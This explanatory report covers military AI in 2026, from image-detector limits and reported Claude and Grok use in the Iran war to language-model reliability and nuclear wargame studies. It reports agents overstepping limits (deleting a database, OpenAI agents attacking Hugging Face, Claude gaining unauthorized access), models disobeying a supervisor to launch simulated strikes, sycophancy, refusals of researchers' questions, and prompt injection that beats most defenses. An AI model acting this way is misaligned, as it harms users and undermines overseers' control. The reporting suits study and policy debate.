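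An army that photographs a new type of camouflage could therefore update its detector quickly and cheaply. It would still need the photographs, and the enemy decides when to change the camouflage. Detecting vehicles in the field is also harder than this test. The test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were clearly visible, so the detector mostly had to tell similar vehicles apart. A detector using drone or satellite images would first have to find them.

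Decoys and patterns designed to trigger the wrong label are more direct ways to deceive a model. Open-vocabulary models, which connect pictures with words, could add a new weakness because they might also respond to words painted on a vehicle. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a study for the Australian Defence College, Layton (2021) argued that AI would be most useful in war to "find and fool", because machine learning finds hidden objects better and much faster than people do but is also easy to deceive. He expected both sides to exploit such weaknesses. The results on camouflage fit his description five years later. So does the experience of Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapons maker, who told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

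### What puzzles show about adaptation

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, bears on Cummings's point about adapting to new conditions. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old ones helps little.

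In May 2025, the leading models scored about 3%. By September 2026, the highest claimed score was about 95%. If that claim is right, it is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what was in its training data. A model that infers a new rule from three examples does something the Air Force's missile detector could not.

Performance on grid puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model will interpret sensor data, however. A puzzle grid is small, clean and complete, and its examples are always correct, so a solver can check a proposed rule against them. A radar image is noisy, may lack the information needed to answer the question, and comes with no examples to check against. An enemy may also have tried to make it misleading. General progress does not always improve how well models read images either, since GPT-5.4 averaged 64% on the satellite photographs, below the much older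 GPT-4o.

Better reasoning could still help indirectly. A model might flag a "launcher" detected in a farmyard as doubtful because no road there is wide enough for one. That would address the overconfidence that worried Simpson, but none of these tests measured whether models can do this.

### Where the shortage has moved

Skeptics can accept all of these results and still argue that data is scarce, but at a different stage of the process. Labels matter less than they did, but armed forces now lack relevant images that developers are allowed to use, reliable knowledge of what those images show, and realistic tests.

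Radar images are scarce. Inkawhich had about 110,000 public radar images for his basic tuning, while one of the web-trained models used about 1.7 billion images. The most valuable images are often secret, and the companies that build the largest models can't train on them without a government's permission. Vasankari argues that data is now the main constraint on military AI and suggests federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. In his own sonar research, the models failed because the sensor data was poor, and pretraining can't restore details that a sensor never recorded.

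People who sell military AI make a similar case. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded Smack Technologies, says "There is no training set for World War Three". He was talking mainly about planning large operations. His company sells models trained on military data, so he has a reason to stress the lack of it. Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, says they are building tools to make openly available models usable in classified settings. If he is right, secrecy makes military use of these models slower and more expensive but doesn't permanently prevent it.

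It can be harder to establish what an image shows, which engineers call the ground truth. Simpson could say that his program was right a quarter of the time only because somebody knew where the missiles were. In a war, nobody may know for weeks whether a burned-out shape was a launcher or a decoy, and a model can't learn from mistakes that nobody has identified. Even in peacetime, Lai and colleagues used a language model to draft many of their answers and people to correct them.

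Tests are also often too easy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, criticizes researchers for relying on single accuracy figures that don't measure how well a model generalizes. A buyer who saw only the first row of the table above, for example, would wrongly expect 98% accuracy in the field. Chen and colleagues add that pretraining data may overlap with test data, which would inflate the results, and that restrictions on radar data often prevent outsiders from checking them.

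The data shortage can shrink, though. Commercial satellite companies now publish free radar images, which Inkawhich recommends as training data. War also produces data, such as the combat footage that the Ukrainian company used to train its drone software. Combat data helps more in the third year of a war than in the first week, when an army may face equipment that it has never recorded from the right angle.

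### What is left of the critique

| Part of the critique | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each new target needs thousands of labeled images | Answered, if the developer has plenty of unlabeled images from the same kind of sensor |
| A system can only find objects on a fixed list | Answered for broad categories; weakened for telling similar vehicles apart |
| The slightest change makes a model useless | Answered, since adapted models coped with a new radar band |
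| Nobody has enough pictures of rare equipment | Weakened by synthetic images, which work when the generator can depict the equipment accurately |
| A large change in angle or background ruins accuracy | Weakened where pretraining included similar images; otherwise intact |
| Models are confident when they are wrong | Intact, because few of the tests measure confidence |
| Enemies can hide targets and deceive models | Intact, although developers can now respond faster |
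| Nobody can test a model realistically before a war | Intact, and a larger model does not change it |

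## How reliable are frontier language models in military and intelligence work?

Skeptics built much of their case on systems that label images, but armed forces now also use frontier language models, which fail in different ways. A language model may add a false detail to an intelligence summary, answer the same question differently the next day, or do more than its user asked. Some of these failures have become rarer as models have improved, while others are almost as common as before.

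### What the US military uses them for

The firmest evidence comes from on-the-record statements. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude at the Pentagon and other national security agencies. He was in a contract dispute at the time, so he had reason to stress Claude's usefulness.

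In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war against Iran. According to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, he said the tools sift large amounts of data in seconds and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, went further in a sworn statement to a federal court in June, writing that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", according to The Debrief. Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* that Stanley also wrote that "frontier workflows" in Maven had enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He added that users of one Pentagon network process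 about 1.5 billion words a day for logistics, predictive analytics and planning.

Stanley was writing in support of xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued the company over the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. Stanley argued that shutting down the turbines would harm national security. He identified none of the 2,000 targets, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*.

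The phrase Stanley used refers to Maven, which first ran on Claude, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, though headlines credited Grok with the strikes. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report in which unnamed people familiar with the program said that Maven and Claude together had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They also said that the military used the system to assess the results of strikes and that commanders had come to depend on it. The public record supports the claim that language models helped develop targets, but it doesn't establish which model did which part of the work.

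The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons for each target and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The report covers the whole system, so it is unclear whether a language model does either job. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan says an Air Force general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to send threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Much of that gain could come from ordinary software or narrow machine learning rather than a language model.

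US adversaries also use these models. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. More than 120 House Democrats later asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the school. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

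The preliminary investigation points to outdated intelligence, a problem that predates AI. TRT World, citing The New York Times, reports that officers used this intelligence to generate the coordinates. A wall had separated the school from a neighboring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as an active target. Craig Jones, who studies targeting at Newcastle University, told the newspaper that AI might also have mistaken the school for a military site, and that nobody could yet rule this out.

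If the preliminary finding holds, the case is little evidence of how often language models make mistakes. It still matters for how they should be used, because a language model can pass on an outdated record as smoothly as a mislabeled image. Fast targeting leaves less time to notice such errors. Stanley's figures work out to about one target every three minutes, although many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long in advance. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

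### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that select and engage targets with no person involved. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected to such surveillance mainly because of democratic values and to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. He accepted that these weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but wrote that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

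Anthropic also had doubts about work that Claude was reportedly already doing. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a company official said the chief worry was that Anthropic had not validated the model for compiling targeting lists. The official also said Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

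Anthropic refused to supply its AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in such weapons, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself, within the law, how to use a tool it had bought. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with a "God complex".

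In a March podcast quoted by Washington Technology, Michael also worried about depending on a single tool, about a rogue developer who might poison a model, and about models that hallucinate or "do not follow instructions". He feared that Claude would not act at all, while Amodei feared that it would act wrongly if the military trusted it too much.

The courts took up Michael's concern. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a judge in California struck down one designation, finding that it was retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

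In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, but it did not find that this had ever happened. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

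The Pentagon has meanwhile turned to other suppliers. By May 2026, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Changing suppliers removes Anthropic's restrictions but not Amodei's concern, which was about frontier models in general.

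### Invented facts

A language model builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. A false date or unit number can be as likely as the true one, especially on a subject that rarely came up in training. Most tests make the problem worse by giving no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model for high scores teach it to guess.

OpenAI's 2025 article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and was wrong on 26% of all questions. The two models were right about equally often, o4-mini on 24% of questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 22%.

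SimpleQA is hard by design, and the models couldn't look anything up, so neither figure applies directly when an analyst gives a model documents to summarize. But the comparison shows that a developer can remove most invented answers without making a model know more. The resulting model often declines to answer, which headquarters staff in a hurry may not want.

### Different answers to the same question

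Many models choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same task can diverge early and produce different results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates an airline's customer service desk, and they used the 26 tasks whose answer keys another team had verified.

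They turned off the deliberate randomness where they could. Some variation remained, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy the servers are. They then scored consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A model that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always succeeds.

| Successful attempts out of five | Consistency score for that task |
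|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The score falls steeply because a user can plan around a task that a model always fails, but not around one it fails at random. Consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, and separately made the models' tools fail about a fifth of the time. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did worse when the wording changed, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Two staff officers who ask for the same assessment in different words could therefore get different results without knowing it.

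### Agreement with the user

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting habit of agreement is called sycophancy. In *SycEval*, a 2025 paper, Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The chatbots changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases, switching to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%.

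Those chatbots are old now, and the rate for current models may be lower. The tendency matters in intelligence work because analysts often start with a hypothesis. An officer who asks whether a convoy could be a missile unit has already suggested the answer. A Princeton paper quoted in Washington Technology found that a popular chatbot's default replies raised users' confidence while "bringing them no closer to the truth".

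### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. It is trained to follow the instructions and treat the documents as information, but nothing in its design enforces the difference. Someone who writes a document can therefore include text that the model may treat as an instruction.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of the many defenses that developers have proposed, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the defenses' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

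This weakness is worse for an intelligence agency than for most businesses, because much of an agency's job is reading text written by opponents. Ordinary tests are also less likely to reveal this failure than any other. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so their results describe how models behave when nobody is trying to mislead them.

### The gap between can do and does reliably

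METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

METR fits a smooth curve to its results, in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Extending the curve through those two points gives a 90% success rate on tasks of about seven minutes and 99% on tasks of about seven seconds. The extension is crude, since at such high success rates a few badly written tasks could explain most of the failures. Still, it shows why the same model can be impressive in a demonstration and disappointing in daily use.

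Newer models can complete longer tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 12 hours. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling about every four months. However, most of METR's tasks are software work, and there is no comparable trend data for planning an operation or checking a target.

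A moderate error rate also compounds when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it finishes correctly only about 60% of the time. Even a low error rate produces many errors when the volume of work is high. Brennan reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If an AI system had contributed to each target and introduced a serious error into 1% of them, officers would have had to catch more than 130 errors.

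Proving that a system is reliable takes far more testing than showing that it can do a task. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite much stricter standards from other industries, such as American aviation regulators' goal of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Five attempts at a task can reveal inconsistency but can't show that a model is safe.

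Whether unreliability matters depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Amodei took a similar position when he supported using Claude for planning but opposed using it to power weapons that fire on their own. It also matters whether people have time to check the output. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that AI companies probably had only one or two people on site to help military users, and that learning how the tools behave was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government".

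### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that completes its task by doing something its user forbade is also unreliable, even if it appears to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Nobody had told them to attack the company. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. Later that summer, OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude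 models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

These events seem to conflict with a more reassuring result from Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents using the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than agents using older ones. The rules included verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. Most violations were minor, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds.

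Both findings can be true. A customer service agent can do only a few things, and its rules are explicit. The agents in the cyber test had more skill, more freedom and a goal that rewarded getting around obstacles. Better agents may break fewer rules but do more damage when they break one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes this pattern, in which most failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, as common among agents. An average error rate hides this difference in severity, so Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

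The Pentagon's lawyers worried about a model that refuses an order, but an agent that takes an order too far could be harder for armed forces to deal with. A refusal is visible at once, while an agent may have crossed into a neutral country's network before anyone notices.

### Do these failures shrink as models improve?

In the Princeton study, models became noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to how often they were right. General Simpson's complaint that his missile detector was "confidently wrong" applies less to the newest language models than to that detector.

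But they did not become consistently better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Recent models generally improved at this on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse. A model can be well calibrated and still lack this ability. If it claims 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an analyst who has time to check only a few answers choose which ones to check.

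Overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially over the same 24 months. The study is limited because it used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, and because a language model judged the rule violations. The choice of measures may also explain part of the result. Robustness, for instance, compares a model's success under disturbance with its own normal success. If a model rises from 60% to 90% accuracy but still loses the same fraction when someone rewords the instructions, its robustness score stays the same, even though it fails far less often, which is what would matter to a commander.

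Greater capability should also make models somewhat more reliable. A model that succeeds at a task every time is consistent, so models become reliable at easy tasks as they improve. Users then tend to move on to harder tasks, where the failures reappear. The skeptics' objection therefore still holds, but mainly for the tasks that armed forces have most recently handed over to models. Hidden instructions are an exception, because an opponent is working to make the model fail, and those failures don't go away just because the task becomes easy.

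### Compared with what?

People make mistakes in this work too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's image recognition. Even the trained analysts were wrong about one time in six.

Human forecasts have a better record. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that wouldn't, and their main fault was too little confidence. Language models have tended to be overconfident, and the Princeton study found the least steady progress in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were very different, though, and a fair comparison would give analysts and models the same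 classified material and the same deadline.

Even if a language model made mistakes only as often as human analysts do, its mistakes would be harder to catch. Two analysts who misread a report usually misread it in different ways, so one can catch the other's mistake. A second opinion from the same model is much less useful than one from a colleague. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and if they all rely on the same model, a weakness in it can mislead many headquarters at the same time.

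## If machines can reason, does war still depend on human judgment?

The argument from judgment holds that even if a model got every fact right, someone would still have to decide what an operation is for and how much harm it is worth. Goldfarb, who studies the economics of technology, and Lindsay, a political scientist, built their theory on that point before language models could draft a plan, weigh competing aims and explain the choice. The theory now faces a harder test because models can do these things.

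### Why cheap prediction could make people more valuable

The theory begins with the economic rule that when one good gets cheaper, people want more of the goods they use with it. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an early version of their 2022 article, apply this rule to decisions, which they divide into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes labeling an image or translating a sentence as well as forecasting. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, so armed forces will do much more of it. Making predictions requires data, and acting on them requires judgment about what is worth doing, so data and judgment both become more valuable.

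If a commander can say in advance exactly what to do in each case, one act of human judgment can cover thousands of decisions, and machines can carry them out. If the cases vary too much for that, someone has to judge each one separately, and easier prediction produces more cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses have one clear treatment, while diabetes or depression requires a doctor to weigh the particular patient's needs.

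Whether AI replaces people in a task therefore depends on how much good data the task offers and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

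Businesses can often work with reliable data and clear goals because they operate among stable institutions and common standards. In war, data is unreliable, and governments, allies and commanders disagree about what they want.

The theory also predicts that armed forces will need more education and coordination. As AI extends what junior personnel can do, they will have to check the data behind its predictions and understand the local politics. Enemies will then attack the things that AI depends on. They can poison data, adopt tactics missing from a model's training data, or place their forces where any strike will be controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty, friction and controversy, unlike the many writers who expect speed.

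Most of this argument is inferred from economics and military history, with little direct evidence from armed forces that rely on AI. It also assumes that machines won't supply judgment as well as prediction, since better machine prediction makes human judgment more valuable only if they don't.

### One decision, taken apart

Suppose a drone films a vehicle in a farmyard, and an officer has to decide whether to attack it. The data are the video, a radio intercept and a record of who lives on the farm. The prediction is that the vehicle is probably a missile launcher, with a family in the house beside it. The action is to fire or hold back. Judgment is deciding how bad it would be to let a launcher escape and how bad it would be to harm the family.

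Call the first harm L and the second C, and let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. If a strike would certainly destroy the vehicle and harm the family, then striking is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

An officer who rates L at 10 and C at 4 will fire if p is above 40%. A second officer who also rates L at 10 but rates C at 9 will fire only if p is above 90%. If the model's estimate of p is 80%, the first officer fires and the second doesn't, although both believe the estimate. A better prediction can sometimes end the disagreement, since both would fire at 95%. But a third officer who rates L at 10 and C at 12 wouldn't fire even if p were 100%.

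The formula leaves out some obvious options, such as waiting an hour for the family to leave. Someone had to decide which options to compare and where to point the drone. Those choices also involve judgment, and they come before any prediction.

### What language models change

An image classifier would have supplied only the probability p. A language model can suggest waiting, estimate both harms, check the rules of engagement and explain its recommendation. It can also read the commander's orders and past decisions and predict the commander's judgment about how much weight to give the family's safety. According to an essay published by CSIS, the line between machine prediction and human judgment is likely to blur in practice.

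Language models weaken a step in the theory because they can follow an order in ordinary language and apply it to a case the order doesn't mention, while conventional software needs exact conditions. Machines could therefore take over more tasks. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that the recent excitement about AI came from advances in machine learning rather than from progress toward automating the human mind, so they were describing a narrower technology than the one armed forces now use.

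However, a model that predicts human judgment has to predict the judgment of a particular person or group. If it forecasts that a colonel would accept a strike, the colonel may read the forecast and disagree, and the colonel's answer is what counts. When two allies want different things from a war, they may have no shared preference for a model to predict.

The evidence so far suggests that models predict human choices only moderately well. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that student groups had used in four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the students' action 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the simulations had a second round, in which agreement fell to 16–33%.

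The models' disagreement with the students isn't necessarily a fault, since the students weren't experienced officials and the researchers didn't measure whose choices were better. But the match got worse as the crisis developed, which would matter to a staff that relied on a model to anticipate its commander. The models also justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, even though their choices, like the students', became more severe in the second round. A reassuring explanation is therefore a poor guide to how forceful the recommended action is.

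### Does a commander need a stake in the outcome?

Lindsay has since restated the theory as an argument against AGI in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025). He objects that AI has no "skin in the game", while people in war are resolved to kill and die. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Sensors can now observe, models can predict and weapons can act, but Lindsay thinks judgment remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. He concludes that technology can't automate the whole decision cycle.

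He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, closer to what others call superintelligence. He accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. A system could therefore plan campaigns better than any general staff and still not count as AGI by his definition, so his forecast is less reassuring for armed forces than it seems. His point that AI companies and defense contractors profit from predictions of AGI is stronger, but it shows only that people should check the predictions.

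Lindsay's claim about having a stake needs more support than he gives it. A chess program can win without caring whether it does. People prefer some decision-makers to have no stake, which is why a judge with shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it. Lindsay could reply that a judge knows what loss is and has to answer for the verdict. That is a reason to hold a person responsible for a decision, but it doesn't show that a machine would weigh the options badly.

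### Would people in the loop lose the war?

James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, takes nearly the opposite view in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. He imagines millions of software agents attacking networks and satellites while thousands of drone swarms strike on land, at sea and in the air. If the fighting changes every second, a force that pauses for human decisions falls behind an enemy that doesn't. He therefore thinks a force will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", approving each action, or even "on the loop", supervising and stepping in when necessary.

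This is a scenario, and his present-day evidence shows only that AI makes targeting faster. He says that Maven sped up targeting fivefold and that Claude added another tenfold, which reverses the figures Steckler's official gave. Neither set of figures shows that a side lost a battle because a person took time to decide. His argument is strongest for tasks that already leave only seconds to respond, such as stopping an incoming missile or closing a breached network.

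Lacey leaves more to human judgment than his headline claim suggests. He thinks humans must still decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have come close to starting nuclear wars. Before the war, staff officers working with AI would also write a "commander's intent", perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, setting out the war's aims and limits. This would be the commander's last order to the system, and it would have to include any moral limits. People would still have to fight on the ground if the first exchange didn't settle the war, or if the AI encountered something outside its training and broke down.

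In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Lacey wants judgment specified in advance, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much judgment anyone can write down. A long order could cover many contingencies, and a capable model could fill its gaps sensibly. But the aims of a war can change during the fighting. Suppose that in the third hour the enemy offers to give up the disputed territory in exchange for a ceasefire, and an ally threatens to leave the war if the offer is refused. A government might not know what it wanted until it faced that choice, and a system built never to slow down would have to guess what the government would decide.

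### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have studied how language models use this kind of discretion by putting them in charge of simulated states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early work. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in wargames between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In another study, models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later experiment in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

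The best-known recent experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave the models descriptions of them without numbers.

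At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to at least a threat to attack the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached a strategic threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
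| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. At most, a losing side reduced its violence. Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. King's College London's *shall we play a game*, Payne's summary for general readers, says opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear attack. In the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear-level moves, including signals, and the figure at the tactical threshold is 18%.

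GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of six without. Someone who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it restrained. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

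The models also identified dangers without acting on them. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then made a strategic nuclear threat.

### How much the game explains

Payne's rules probably account for some of the escalation. Each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Every game had a winner, including the three that reached all-out nuclear war. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and the rules included no public that would have to live with the destruction.

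The scoring may also exaggerate how often players used nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a hidden number and counted every option at 450 or above as tactical use. A strategic nuclear threat scored 850, so it seems to count as use. One Claude player chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

The accident rule added to the totals by giving nuclear-level moves a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps worse. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that accidents could only escalate. Two of the three all-out wars were such accidents, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still extreme step. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

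Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises, since they show only how models behave. They suspect that this behavior comes partly from the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyze threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, while private doubts rarely reach the training data. Payne himself raises another possibility, that models don't feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If he is right, Lindsay's point about having a stake would apply to ability after all.

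Newer tests make Payne's result look less general. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with AI players that could write any move they liked. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed several things from Payne's design, so they can't say which change mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

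Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test without a game. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although the difference may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

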